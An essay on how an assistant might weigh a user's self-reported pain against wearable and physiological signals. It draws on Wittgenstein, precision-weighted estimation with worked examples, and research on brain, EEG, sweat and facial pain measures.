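Economists have their own reason for looking past what people say, which is that people give up little by saying it. A user loses nothing by typing 8 instead of 5, but may lose a day's pay by staying in bed. The prospect of a loss should discourage careless answers and make exaggeration less attractive, unless the person stands to gain more than they would lose. The economists' argument is therefore strongest against deliberate misreporting.

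Some economists have gone further and argued that choices reveal everything worth knowing about people's feelings, since rational people choose whatever makes them feel best. *Back to Bentham?* answers them with an imaginary man who has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. Anyone who looked only at his choices would conclude that the shock didn't bother him, though his gasp shows that it did. The cold-water volunteers had normal memories, and most of them still chose the trial with more pain. Choices depend on what people remember and expect, so they can repeat errors of memory instead of correcting them.

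Engineers who design safety equipment follow the rule that a person's word should not override a sensor reading. A light curtain stops an industrial press when a hand breaks the beam, whatever the operator says about where the hand is. A carbon monoxide alarm has to sound even if everyone in the house feels fine, partly because the gas affects their judgement. The rule also makes sense for some bodily readings. A dangerously low blood oxygen reading calls for action even when the patient doesn't feel short of breath, once someone has checked that the sensor is on properly.

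In these cases, the sensor detects the danger itself, or something very close to it, and a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. Neither condition holds when a watch's pulse reading conflicts with a person's pain rating. An unbroken beam shows that no hand is there, but a person with a calm pulse can still be in pain, and either overestimating or underestimating that pain can do harm.

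### Claims about the world and claims about experience

The engineer's rule works for claims about the world, such as "I am sitting down." If the user's phone is moving at running pace, the assistant has good reason to doubt that claim, although someone else may be carrying the phone. But "It hurts" is a claim about experience, which the assistant can't observe directly. A sensor reading is evidence for or against it only if we assume something about how people in pain behave or how their bodies react.

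Observed signals are best at correcting misattribution, because claims about causes are claims about the world. Someone who puts their chest pain down to indigestion may be having a heart attack, which a heart tracing and a blood test can reveal. The doctor who tells them so isn't disputing that their chest hurts. Djordjevic and Saab point out that a psychiatrist can correct a patient's sincere self-diagnosis of depression, because the criteria include signs such as weight loss and disturbed sleep. The psychiatrist can correct the patient about which condition they have without denying that they feel miserable.

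The same distinction applies to lies, so sensors will catch false claims about what people can do far more often than false claims about what they feel. A video of someone lifting an arm can disprove their claim that they can't lift it, but not a claim that lifting it hurts. This is true however often people feign pain, which is a separate and disputed question.

People often describe a feeling and their behaviour in the same sentence. Suppose the user had written, "My back is an 8 and I haven't been able to get out of bed today." The 9,000 steps recorded by the watch would be strong evidence against the second claim. They would also give the assistant some reason to ask about the pain rating, since someone who is wrong about having stayed in bed may also have been careless with the rating. The user might reply that they meant this evening, after the walk made the pain worse. The step count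 would then have led the user to correct a detail about the day, and the pain rating would still be 8.

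## The case for combining both, with the arithmetic

In that exchange, the assistant never had to choose between the user and the watch. Some people would handle a real conflict by combining the two sources. They would treat the report and the signal as fallible evidence of the same pain, and weight each by how accurate it usually is.

Djordjevic and Saab defend a medical version of this view, in which self-report remains the ground truth for pain and physiological measurements augment it. They reject the hope of a "pain meter" that would work like a glucose meter. A blood test can reveal high blood sugar in someone with no symptoms, and a doctor can treat it without asking how the patient feels. A pain meter used this way could find severe pain in a patient who felt nothing, and the doctor might then prescribe a drug for it. They also reject the idea that pain is private, which they trace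 to Beecher and McCaffery.

### Subjective but not private

Djordjevic and Saab agree that pain is subjective, because it exists only as someone's experience and depends on that person's history and expectations. A person who has had stable angina for years probably feels chest pain differently from someone who has never had it before and thinks they are dying. Calling pain private adds the claim that only the person in pain can know what the word "pain" refers to in their case. Djordjevic and Saab compare pain to a nutrition plan, which can suit one person's metabolism, culture and beliefs without being private.

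Their argument against this claim draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In plain steps, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose pain is private, so that only the feeling itself makes something a pain, and only the person who has the feeling can know what it is.
2. Crying, wincing and saying "it hurts" would then have only an accidental connection with pain.
3. An adult who sees a child crying and infers that she is in pain can't be inferring that she has the adult's own pain. The adult must be inferring that she has something similar.
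4. To judge that two things are similar, the adult would have to compare them, and the adult has no access to the child's experience.
5. So nobody could ever understand, assess or treat another person's pain.
6. People do all of this every day, so pain is not private.

The fourth step is the weakest. A mechanic who hears a familiar knock can infer a familiar fault without taking the engine apart. Likewise, the adult could reason that the child has a similar body and graze, and so probably a similar feeling. Djordjevic and Saab could reply that the mechanic can open the engine to check, while nobody can check the child's experience directly. But it isn't obvious that an inference has to be checkable in this way to be reasonable.

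Wittgenstein himself goes further and questions whether even the sufferer could give a private word a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes his example of someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. If "S" means whatever the person is feeling as they write, they can never be wrong, so the entry states no fact. If "S" means the sensation they named earlier, they must already have given "S" a meaning, and remembering that they did so can't give it one. Wittgenstein compares relying on such a memory to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its contents are true.

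Wittgenstein then imagines that the diarist finds that the sensation comes whenever a gauge shows their blood pressure rising. This gives "S" a public use, since it could simply mean "the feeling of my blood pressure rising". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that every reading of this argument is controversial, including its own, and Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, denies that the diary passage is cogent.

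The case for combining sources needs only the modest point that people learn the word "pain" in circumstances others can observe, which is a weaker claim than the diary requires. Van Rysewyk (2023), in *A perspective on the role of language about pain*, describes how adults teach children which of their reactions justify saying "pain" and correct them when they misuse it. Djordjevic and Saab mention a study in which boys aged three to six who had just had surgery often used "pain" for nausea, fear and anxiety too. If injuries and behaviour help to teach people what the word means, they can hardly be irrelevant to whether it applies.

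That still doesn't show how accurate any particular report is, just as two people can agree on what a mile is and both misjudge the distance to the station.

Wittgenstein's account also raises a difficulty for doing arithmetic with reports. The historian Joanna Bourke, in *What Is Pain?*, quotes his remark that "the verbal expression of pain replaces crying and does not describe it." If "my back hurts" works like a groan, it seems odd to ask how large its error is. The comparison with a groan is plausible for "ow!", but less so for a pain rating of 8 that the user chose after thinking about the scale. Djordjevic and Saab treat reports as testimony, which a listener can believe to a greater or lesser degree.

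### The trouble with "augment"

In most of Djordjevic and Saab's examples of augmenting a report, the measurement doesn't conflict with the report because it provides information the patient didn't give. A measurement can show that an opioid has reached its receptors, but only the patient can confirm that it has relieved the pain. Other measurements might show what process is producing the pain and so help a doctor choose a treatment. Mackey and colleagues likewise want biomarkers to complement reports by distinguishing the mechanisms behind different chronic pain conditions.

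None of this settles what an assistant should do when the user reports a pain level of 8 and a signal suggests a 2. Djordjevic and Saab write that the patient's narrative always determines how the pain is. If so, no signal could change an estimate of how much it hurts, and their view on that question amounts to deferring to the patient. Yet they also write that listeners give testimony a certain degree of credence. Unless that credence is total, other evidence should count for something, and they don't say how much.

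### Weighting by precision

Statisticians' standard way to combine unbiased sources whose errors are unrelated is to weight each source in proportion to its precision, which is one over its error variance. Error variance is the average of the squared errors, so a source with an error variance of 4 is typically wrong by about 2 points. If two such sources have error variances A and B, and weights w and 1 − w, the error variance of the combined estimate is w²A + (1 − w)²B. This is smallest when w = B/(A + B), which equals (1/A)/(1/A + 1/B), the first source's share of the total precision. If the first source has an error variance of 1 and the second has 4, the first gets 80% of the weight and the second gets 20%.

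Suppose that pain among people like the user has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. Before the user reports anything, the best guess is 5, and this guess has a precision of 1/4. The user then reports an 8, with an error variance of 1. The estimate is:

(0.25 × 5 + 1 × 8) / (0.25 + 1) = 7.4

The assistant adjusts the reported 8 to 7.4 before looking at any physiological or behavioural data, because an 8 from a group whose pain centres on 5 is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

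Suppose we also have a signal that, converted to the same scale, gives a pain score of 2 on its own. Its error variance depends on its correlation with pain, ρ, and equals 4 × (1 − ρ²)/ρ², where 4 is the variance of pain in the group. Two published correlations, 0.15 and 0.61, serve as examples of a weak signal and a strong one.

| Evidence | Signal's error variance | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
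| Report only | – | 7.40 | 0.89 |
| Report and weak signal (0.15) | 174 | 7.38 | 0.89 |
| Report and strong signal (0.61) | 6.75 | 6.83 | 0.85 |

The weak signal lowers the estimate by less than 0.03, partly because a reading of 2 is not unusual for such a noisy signal. But even a reading two standard deviations below the signal's average, which fewer than one person in 40 would have, would lower the estimate by only 0.13.

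The strong signal lowers the estimate by almost 0.6, though the typical error barely shrinks. Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, make the same point about sight and hearing. Combining two sources helps most when they are about equally accurate, and very little when one is much noisier.

Mackey and colleagues hope to get further by combining many biomarkers, as do Djordjevic and Saab. About 26 weak signals would together be as informative as one strong one if their errors were unrelated. But sweating, pulse and pupil size all respond to fear as well as to pain, so fear can cause errors in all three at once. If the errors of the 26 signals correlated with one another at 0.5, the signals would together be only as informative as about two weak signals with unrelated errors.

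### When the assumptions fail

Errors in the report and the signal may also be correlated. *StackingNet*, a 2026 paper on combining the predictions of AI models, gives the general rule, which accounts for how much each pair of errors varies together. If the errors of the report and the strong signal correlate at about 0.38, the signal gets no weight and the estimate returns to 7.4. If they correlate at 0.5, the signal's weight becomes negative, so a reading of 2 raises the estimate to 7.7.

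This makes sense, though it looks perverse, if fear raises both pain ratings and pulse rates. A calm pulse then suggests that the user isn't frightened, and so that fear hasn't inflated the pain rating of 8.

A signal may also track something other than pain, such as fitness or a bad night's sleep. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007). Nineteen people saw a brief image and heard a burst of noise at the same time, each from one of five positions, and reported where each had come from. The noise seemed closer to the image than it was, but this effect was weaker when the two were further apart.

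Körding and colleagues explained this with a model of an observer who is unsure whether the image and the noise have one cause or two. The observer makes an estimate for each case, combining the image and the noise by precision if there is one cause and keeping them apart if there are two, then averages the estimates according to how likely each case is. This model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's responses, and a model that always combined the image and the noise did far worse.

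The same method works for pain. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before any readings, that the strong signal tracks the user's pain. If it doesn't, its readings vary just as much but are unrelated to pain. A report of 8 and a reading of 2 would be unlikely if both tracked the same pain, so the chance that the signal tracks pain falls to 21%. The pain estimate is then 7.3 instead of 6.8.

A more extreme reading can have less effect. In this model, a reading of 4 lowers the estimate by 0.13, but a reading of 0 lowers it by only 0.07, because it is more likely to be irrelevant. Nurses reason this way when a monitor shows no pulse in a patient who is chatting, so they check the sensor first. The 50% starting chance was only an assumption, though. According to *Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise*, the starting chance in such models represents how often signals of these kinds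 share a source in a given environment. For a watch and a sore back, that chance will differ between a user who sits at a desk and one who is training for a marathon.

The worked example also treats 0.15 and 0.61 as correlations with pain, but researchers calculate such figures from pain ratings. If the errors in the ratings and the signal are unrelated, these figures understate the signal's correlation with pain. Error accounts for a fifth of the variance in the example's ratings, so a signal that correlates with ratings at 0.61 would correlate with pain at 0.68 (0.61/√0.8). That would lower the estimate further, to 6.6.

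If the signal shares the ratings' errors, however, it can look like a much better measure of pain than it is. A signal that tracked the errors perfectly but didn't track pain at all would still correlate with the ratings at 0.45.

Relying on ratings also makes it hard to show that combining helps. Scheller and Nardini argue that researchers should compare a combined estimate with the best single source for each person. In their simulations, comparing it with the best source for the group could produce false positives up to 100% of the time. But if ratings are the ground truth, the rating always gets a perfect score, and no combination can beat it. Researchers would need another test, such as whether the combined estimate predicts what patients say when they reconsider better than the rating does.

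These calculations also treat pain ratings as cardinal, which Djordjevic and Saab themselves object to. The difference between 7.40 and 7.38 is useful for showing that a signal hardly matters, but an assistant shouldn't take either number literally.

### A speaker who may want to mislead

So far, the user's errors have been honest ones. Suppose instead that the user may have a motive to mislead, such as wanting a week off work, and may have chosen the 8 for its effect. The two-case method works here too. If the user is sincere, the estimate from the report alone is 7.4. If the user chose the number purely for effect, the report carries no information about the pain, and the estimate goes back to the group's average of 5. If q is the chance that the number is strategic, the estimate is:

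(1 − q) × 7.4 + q × 5

The weight on the report is 0.8 × (1 − q), so it falls steadily from 0.8 to zero as q rises from 0 to 1.

The assistant has to work out q after seeing the number, because someone who wants time off is unlikely to say 3. Suppose strategic speakers choose 7, 8, 9 and 10 equally often, so 25% of them say 8. About 7% of sincere speakers in this group would say 8, so an 8 is some evidence that the speaker is being strategic, even before the assistant looks at a signal.

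| Chance of a strategic report, before the user answers | Chance after an 8 | Weight on the report | Estimate from the report | Estimate with the strong signal at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.77 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 28% | 0.58 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.32 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 78% | 0.18 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

The estimates in the last column fall quickly because the strong signal lowers them directly and, since it conflicts with the report, also makes a strategic report more likely. With a starting chance of 10%, the strong signal's reading of 2 raises the chance of a strategic report from 28% to 59%. The weak signal raises it only to 29%, so a calm pulse would be almost no evidence that the user was lying.

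It is harsh to assume that a strategic rating carries no information, since people who exaggerate may well be in pain. If they add 2 points to an otherwise honest rating, and the starting chance of exaggeration is 10%, the estimate from the report alone is 7.1 instead of 6.7. Not everyone with a motive to exaggerate does so. If 40% of users would gain from exaggerating and a quarter of those do it, the starting chance is 10%.

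Some people have a motive to understate their pain. Van Rysewyk describes rural communities in Australia and New Zealand where adults commonly mention pain to other adults only when it interferes with work or important social activities. If a farmer from such a community reports a pain level of 3, the assistant should give the report less weight than usual, but it should probably give more weight to an 8 from the same farmer. An assistant that distrusted anyone with a motive to misreport would wrongly discount the 8.

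An average can also mislead when the two possibilities are far apart. The 5.1 in the table combines two estimates, 6.8 if the patient is honest and 3.9 if not. A doctor who treated the pain as a 5.1 would undertreat an honest patient and overtreat a dishonest one. It would be better to consider both possibilities and choose a response based on how much harm each error would do.

### Where the numbers come from

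As long as the user's report is sincere, a weak signal that points to 2 can lower the estimate in this example by at most 0.07, no matter how unreliable the report is. Overruling a sincere 8 because of such a signal is therefore an arithmetic mistake.

The effect of a strong signal depends much more on the inputs. If the report's error variance is 4 instead of 1, the estimate from the report alone is 6.5, and adding the strong signal lowers it to 5.5. Researchers can learn something about this variance by asking people to rate the same stimulus repeatedly, though that won't reveal a consistent bias.

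Somebody also has to choose the group, and the choice changes the estimate. If the user belongs to a pain clinic where the mean is 7, with the same variance, a rating of 8 becomes 7.8 instead of 7.4. The user's own past ratings might be a better starting point than other people's, once the assistant has enough of them.

Prejudice can enter through the same inputs. Djordjevic and Saab describe one clinician who falsely believes that African Americans are less sensitive to pain, and another who puts little trust in a patient they consider "drug-seeking". In the worked example, the first clinician might assume a group mean of 3, which turns the 8 into 7.0. The second might assume an error variance of 4, which turns it into 6.5. A clinician who made both assumptions would get 5.5 without miscalculating.

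Djordjevic and Saab think a probabilistic account helps here because it lets people find exactly where such an error enters. That is an advantage over a doctor's unexplained hunch, but only if someone can inspect the inputs.

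## How well brain, body and face reveal pain

The weak and strong signals in the worked example have real counterparts. In *Exploring Electroencephalography for Chronic Pain Biomarkers*, Bott, Turgut and colleagues (2026) used recordings of brain activity to predict which of 623 patients reported more pain (between-person prediction), and their best correlation was 0.15. In *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) scanned one woman's brain on 23 days to predict when she reported more pain (within-person prediction), and reached a correlation of 0.61.

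### How a brain signature works

A brain signature is a fixed formula that turns a brain scan into a single number. Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and estimates the activity in each. To build a signature for pain, researchers scan volunteers while applying heat to their skin, and ask them to rate the pain after each burst. A program then finds a weight for every voxel so that the weighted activity adds up to roughly the rating. Real signatures use thousands of voxels, but in one with only three, weighted 2, 1 and −1, a scan showing activity of 3, 2 and 1 would score 6 + 2 − 1 = 7.

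With that many weights, a program can by luck match the ratings it learned from. Researchers therefore build the pattern from all participants but one, predict that person's ratings, and repeat this for each participant. In a harder test, they apply the finished pattern, unchanged, to people from a separate study.

Tor Wager and colleagues published the best-known example, the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), in 2013. They built it from brain scans of healthy people who felt painful heat. By 2020, researchers had tested it in more than 40 groups of participants, according to *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (Van Oudenhove, Kragel and colleagues, 2020). That study applied the NPS to 165 healthy people who felt heat on the skin, or pressure in the gullet, stomach, rectum or vulva. The NPS responded to the unpleasant stimulation in 98%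 of them.

That figure comes from comparing two conditions in the same person. Classifying a scan with one cut-off for everybody is harder. When Van Oudenhove and colleagues applied a single cut-off to scans from 18 studies of pain, negative emotion and demanding mental tasks, the NPS had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 92%. At those rates, if 10% of the people scanned were in pain, only about half of the people it flagged would be in pain.

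The NPS also explains little of why the same heat hurts more on some occasions than on others. In several early studies, it did not detect the pain relief people got from a placebo. It therefore faces one side of the dilemma that Robinson, Staud and Price posed for brain measures.

Woo, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, built a second signature, SIIPS1, to fill this gap. They removed from each scan whatever the temperature and the NPS could explain, then looked for a pattern that predicted what was left of the ratings. They trained it on 137 people and tested it on 46 others. In one test, 17 people rated the same medium heat 5.1 on average after a tone they associated with strong pain, and 3.4 after a tone they associated with mild pain. SIIPS1 accounted for part of that difference and the NPS didn't, though the evidence for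 SIIPS1 in this small group was weak.

Together, the two signatures explained 25.7% of the variance in ratings of single bursts of heat. When Woo and colleagues averaged over 25 bursts, the share rose to 89.4%.

A simple model shows why averaging helps so much. Suppose pain accounts for 25.7% of the variance in the signatures' output and random noise for the other 74.3%. Averaging 25 scans of equally painful heat leaves the variance from pain unchanged but divides the noise variance by 25, to about 3.0% of the original total. Pain then accounts for 25.7/(25.7 + 3.0), or about 90%, of the remaining variance, almost exactly the observed figure.

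This works only because they grouped trials with similar ratings. If they had averaged 25 trials at random, the differences in pain would have shrunk along with the noise, and in this model the share would have stayed at about 26%. Woo and colleagues point out that the signatures were applied without information about which groups were more painful, and that researchers could group trials by treatment instead. That is a good answer for a drug trial, where the same stimulus can be repeated under each treatment. But it doesn't help assess a person whose back hurts this afternoon, because that pain can't be repeated 25 times and averaged.

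All 183 participants were also healthy, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a pain disorder. They controlled when the heat started and stopped, so they could compare brain scans with and without it. Someone with constant back pain can't provide a pain-free scan for comparison.

### Telling who is in more pain

Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, tested whether brain scans can show who feels more pain. They gave 101 healthy adolescents and adults the same 48°C heat, and average ratings ranged from almost 0 to 10. The heat activated the expected brain regions, but people who reported more pain showed no more activity. The correlation between the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) and the ratings was 0.002. A model trained on these participants reached 0.13, which was not statistically significant.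 But the scans could distinguish 47°C from 48°C within the same people.

Either the participants felt much the same pain and used the scale differently, or they felt different amounts of pain and the scans didn't detect the difference. Hoeppli and colleagues favour the second explanation. The people who gave low ratings needed a larger rise above 43°C before their ratings reliably changed, which suggests that they felt the heat less keenly. This evidence isn't conclusive, since someone who keeps every rating near the bottom of the scale might also need a larger rise. The researchers also found no differences in mood, anxiety or sleep between people with high and low sensitivity, and took this as evidence against biased reporting.

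Gim, Lee and colleagues challenged both findings in 2024 in *Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI*. Using Hoeppli's data, they combined 11 measures, including age, sex, mood and sleep, and predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.26. In scans of 124 other people, they found a correlation of 0.25 for a newly trained model and 0.20 for the NPS. But when they reanalysed Hoeppli's scans with their own methods, they still found no significant relationship. Hoeppli's team published a reply that year.

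The two sets of scans conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. With around 100 people in each sample, the gap between 0.13 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance. Gim and colleagues argue that a relationship exists, but a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings, which is too little to tell us much about any one person.

Part of the problem may be that the blood-oxygen response differs in size between people for reasons unrelated to pain. Goltermann and Büchel (2024), in *Reduction of inter-individual variance in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, mostly replicated Hoeppli's null result. But they found correlations of 0.29 to 0.44 after subtracting each person's response to a comparison condition.

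Larger samples also help. *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging* (2026) concludes that effects in brain imaging are much smaller than researchers commonly suggest, so typical laboratories often study too few people to detect them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, used six datasets covering 1,046 people. They trained a model on 199 of them and tested it on 200 others who had received the same laser heat. Its predictions correlated with people's average pain ratings at 0.50. It also worked for other kinds of heat and for pressure, though usually less well. Models trained on fewer than about 150 people performed erratically, which may be why the smaller studies disagreed.

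This is the best evidence so far that scans contain some information, though only a modest amount, about who feels more pain from the same stimulus. People's average ratings in the main sample had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so guessing the group's mean for everybody would typically be off by about 1.7 points. Using the scans would reduce the typical error to about 1.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues were also predicting sensitivity to pain they applied themselves. Patients with chronic pain have different conditions, medicines and histories, and researchers don't control the stimulus. Bott and colleagues studied such patients using electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from five countries. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp and is much cheaper than MRI. They tried nine kinds of model, from simple statistics to large neural networks, in 72 configurations.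 The correlations with reported pain ranged from −0.02 to 0.15, and even the best model explained less than 1% of the variance.

The researchers also had the models predict each patient's age, to check that the recordings were usable and the models could learn from them. The best correlation was 0.53. Pain ratings, unlike ages, contain errors, but these can't explain most of the gap between 0.53 and the 0.15 for pain. Even if only half of the variation in ratings reflected real differences in pain, correcting for this would raise 0.15 to only 0.21 (0.15/√0.5). A resting EEG therefore reveals very little about which patient is in more pain. Bott and colleagues suggest that EEG may be more useful for following changes in one patient.

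Other biomarkers can identify a disease well but pain poorly. *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* (Fillingim, Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues, 2025) used blood tests, brain and bone scans, and genetic data from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

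For 35 medical conditions linked to pain, the best biomarkers had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.87. Brain scans reached 0.87 for multiple sclerosis, and blood tests reached 0.83 for gout. For pain that people reported in places such as the back or knee, biomarkers had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.62. This fits the distinction between claims about the world and claims about experience, since a blood test can help show that someone has gout but is a poor guide to whether they are in pain.

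When Fillingim and colleagues added psychological and social information, such as mood and sleep, the AUCs for reported pain rose to between 0.71 and 0.92. Much of this information was also self-reported, so some of the improvement could reflect a general tendency to report problems. Low mood or poor sleep can also result from pain, as well as cause it.

### Predicting who will hurt more

One recent between-person result looks far better than these. In *Predicting Individual Pain Sensitivity Using a Novel Cortical Biomarker Signature* (2025), Chowdhury, Bi and colleagues injected nerve growth factor, a protein that makes the jaw sore for days or weeks, into the jaw muscles of 150 healthy volunteers. The volunteers rated their pain in a diary twice a day.

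The researchers used two measures to predict who would have more pain. One was the speed of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 12 cycles per second, over regions involved in touch and movement. The other was whether the brain's control of the jaw muscle became stronger or weaker after the injections, which they tested with magnetic pulses to the scalp. Volunteers with a slow rhythm and weakened control tended to have more pain. The researchers built their model on the first 100 volunteers and tested it on the last 50, where it had an AUC of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.99). At the best cut-off, sensitivity was 88% and specificity was 79%.

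These figures probably overstate how well the model would do with a new person. The test results cover only 38 of the 50 volunteers, because the researchers left out 12 they couldn't clearly place in the high-pain or low-pain group, and people in the middle are the hardest to classify. The measure of muscle control also compared day 5 with the day of the first injection, so it wasn't available until volunteers had been sore for several days. The alpha rhythm alone, recorded before any injection, had an AUC of 0.83. When Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the analysis with other reasonable ways of calculating the two measures, the test results ranged from 0.73 to 0.88.

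Still, 0.83 from a five-minute recording made before the pain began is impressive, and a hospital might one day use something like it to plan pain relief before an operation. This result need not conflict with Bott's, because the two teams were predicting different things. Chowdhury's volunteers all had the same injection and no pain disorder, while Bott's patients had pain from many causes. Some earlier studies also found no link between a slow alpha rhythm and greater pain, although Chowdhury and colleagues consider them too small to be conclusive.

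A test of this kind predicts which people will tend to hurt more than others after the same injury. Even a very accurate one wouldn't help an assistant decide whether the user's pain rating of 8 today is right. A slow alpha rhythm would make a high rating a little less surprising, but a user with a fast one could still have injured their back badly.

### Following one person's pain

Lee and colleagues asked whether a person's pain is worse now than it was before, which is closer to the question an assistant faces. They repeatedly scanned three women with fibromyalgia over more than half a year. Each session had three ten-minute runs, during which the woman used a trackball to continuously rate her pain. Before the second run, she did an exercise that made the pain worse, such as tightening her muscles or raising her legs. For each woman, the researchers trained a program to link changes in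 the connections between brain regions to changes in her ratings, then tested it on sessions left out of the training.

The first participant completed 23 sessions and the second 28. For single minutes, the correlations between predicted and reported pain were 0.40 and 0.51. They were higher for whole sessions, at 0.61 and 0.65, because averaging reduces the noise here too. With so few sessions, the 0.61 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.89).

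The third participant completed only 12 sessions, fewer than the researchers' minimum of 15, and her model failed. For single minutes, the confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.35 to 0.16, and the intervals for longer periods also included zero. Models built from the first 12 sessions of the other two women also failed. Lee and colleagues suspect that 12 sessions in a row didn't capture enough variety, because models built from 12 sessions drawn from across the study often worked.

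Neither successful model worked for the other woman. When the researchers swapped them, the correlations fell to between −0.27 and 0.04. The first woman's model relied heavily on regions involved in memory, and the second's on regions involved in movement and touch. The same laboratory had designed a signature of lasting pain to work for everyone, but it failed for both women. Two people are too few to show that no common pattern exists, but these results do show that a model can track one person's pain and fail for another patient with the same diagnosis.

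The models were also better at telling bad days from good ones than at following pain from minute to minute. When Lee and colleagues looked only within ten-minute runs, the average correlations were much lower, with confidence intervals of 0.10 to 0.32 for one woman and 0.07 to 0.28 for the other. Slow changes in the brain, the medication or the illness over several months could have helped the models tell days apart. A harder test would be to train a model on the early sessions and have it predict pain in the later ones, as any model in everyday use must.

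The programs might also have learned to detect the act of rating. Each woman watched a bar move on a screen as she rated her pain, so the visual parts of her brain could have revealed where the bar was. The researchers therefore excluded those regions from their main models. Models built from the visual regions alone also predicted the ratings, and for the second woman they did at least as well as the main model. But the researchers had also scanned both women at rest, with no bar and no ratings. From these scans, the main models still predicted how much pain the women reported soon afterwards, and the visual models didn't. This is good evidence that the main models had detected something other than the bar.

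Lee and colleagues didn't test their models on experiences that were intense but painless, so they acknowledge that the models may draw on memory, attention or the effort of judging one's own pain rather than on pain itself. If one of the women usually worried when her pain flared up, a model could have learned to detect the worry. It would then predict severe pain on a day when she was worried about something else, and it would be wrong to trust the scan over her own report.

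Even so, the results support within-person prediction as the more promising approach. But the first woman's model required about eleven and a half hours of scans, and she had to say how much it hurt throughout.

### Heart rate, sweat and facial movement

Few people will ever have 23 brain scans, so developers have tried signals that are easier to collect. One is skin conductance, a measure of how easily a tiny current passes across the skin, which rises with sweating. Sudden pain raises skin conductance within seconds and often raises the heart rate, but a slammed door can have the same effects.

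Many developers test their pain-detection programs on BioVid, a German collection of recordings from 87 volunteers who received heat at four levels. Thiam and colleagues reported in 2019 that a program using skin conductance could distinguish the strongest heat from no heat about 85% of the time in people whose data it had not learned from. Guessing would be right half the time. Adding heart and muscle signals didn't improve the result.

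The experiment made the task easier in two ways. It compared the strongest heat a person would tolerate with no heat, and programs do much worse at telling neighbouring levels apart. The experimenters had also adjusted the temperatures to each volunteer's own threshold and tolerance, which removed much of the difference between people that makes other measures unreliable. Back pain that has lasted for hours also lacks the sudden start that sweat glands respond to.

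Doctors put little trust in such signals alone. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2018 guidelines say that heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs are not valid indicators of pain in critically ill adults, and that staff should use them only as a cue to assess pain in another way. Some monitors combine pulse and sweating to help anaesthetists dose painkillers during surgery. But when a patient is unconscious under general anaesthesia, these monitors track nociception, the nervous system's response to harmful stimuli, rather than the experience of pain.

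Faces carry more specific information. People in sudden pain tend to lower their brows, tighten the muscles around their eyes, raise their upper lip and close their eyes. Trained coders can score each movement from video, and software can now do much of this scoring. Telling a faked grimace from a real one is a separate problem for the software.

In one of the larger clinical tests, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) trained and tested a program on 2,810 photographs of 1,189 surgical patients, using the patients' own 0 to 10 pain ratings as the ground truth. On 120 test images, the program matched the patient's rating exactly 53% of the time, while nurses who judged pain from faces did so about 15% of the time. The program detected about 90% of cases where patients rated their pain 4 or more, and the nurses detected 45%.

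The program estimated pain from faces clearly better than the nurses did, but its average error was still 2.4 points. If that average covers all the images, and more than half of the answers had no error, the wrong answers must have missed by about five points on average. A program with errors that large is a poor reason to doubt a patient, unless it can also identify which of its answers are wrong.

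Photographs taken around an operation also make the program's task easier, because pain after surgery is recent and often sharp. Many people who have had back pain for years no longer wince. An assistant watching the user through a laptop camera might see a neutral face all day, and it would see much the same face if the pain rating were 2.

### People who cannot report

Some people can't rate their own pain, including infants, people with advanced dementia, and patients who are unconscious or heavily sedated. Staff have to observe them instead, usually with a checklist. For young children, many use FLACC, which gives 0 to 2 points each for the face, legs, activity, crying and how easily the child can be consoled. PAINAD, for advanced dementia, scores breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and consolability in the same way. In intensive care, the Critical-Care Pain Observation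 Tool covers the face, body movements, muscle tension and how well the patient tolerates the ventilator.

Researchers can't check these scales against the person's own rating, so they test them indirectly. The simplest test is whether scores rise during something that would hurt most people. In 2006, Gélinas and colleagues published a study of the intensive care tool in 105 patients after heart surgery. Scores were higher when staff turned the patients in bed than at rest. Many of these patients were unconscious at first and later woke up, so the researchers could also ask them about their pain. Their answers were associated with the scores, which gives some reason to trust the tool in patients who haven't woken up.

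Being turned in bed can be disturbing as well as painful, so a scale that measured any kind of distress would pass the same test. Researchers can also check whether scores fall after a painkiller, but opioids make people drowsy, and drowsy patients move and grimace less even if their pain is unchanged. No single test rules out every alternative explanation, so a scale needs to pass several.

Another method is to compare a new tool with an old one. An Australian phone app, now sold as PainChek, analyses a short video of the face, and a carer completes a checklist about the person's voice, movement and behaviour. Atee and colleagues reported in 2017 that its scores for people with dementia correlated at about 0.88 with the Abbey Pain Scale, an observer checklist. This agreement is useful if the aim is to help busy carers match a careful observer, but it can't show that either tool is right,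 because both would miss someone who lies still and silent in pain.

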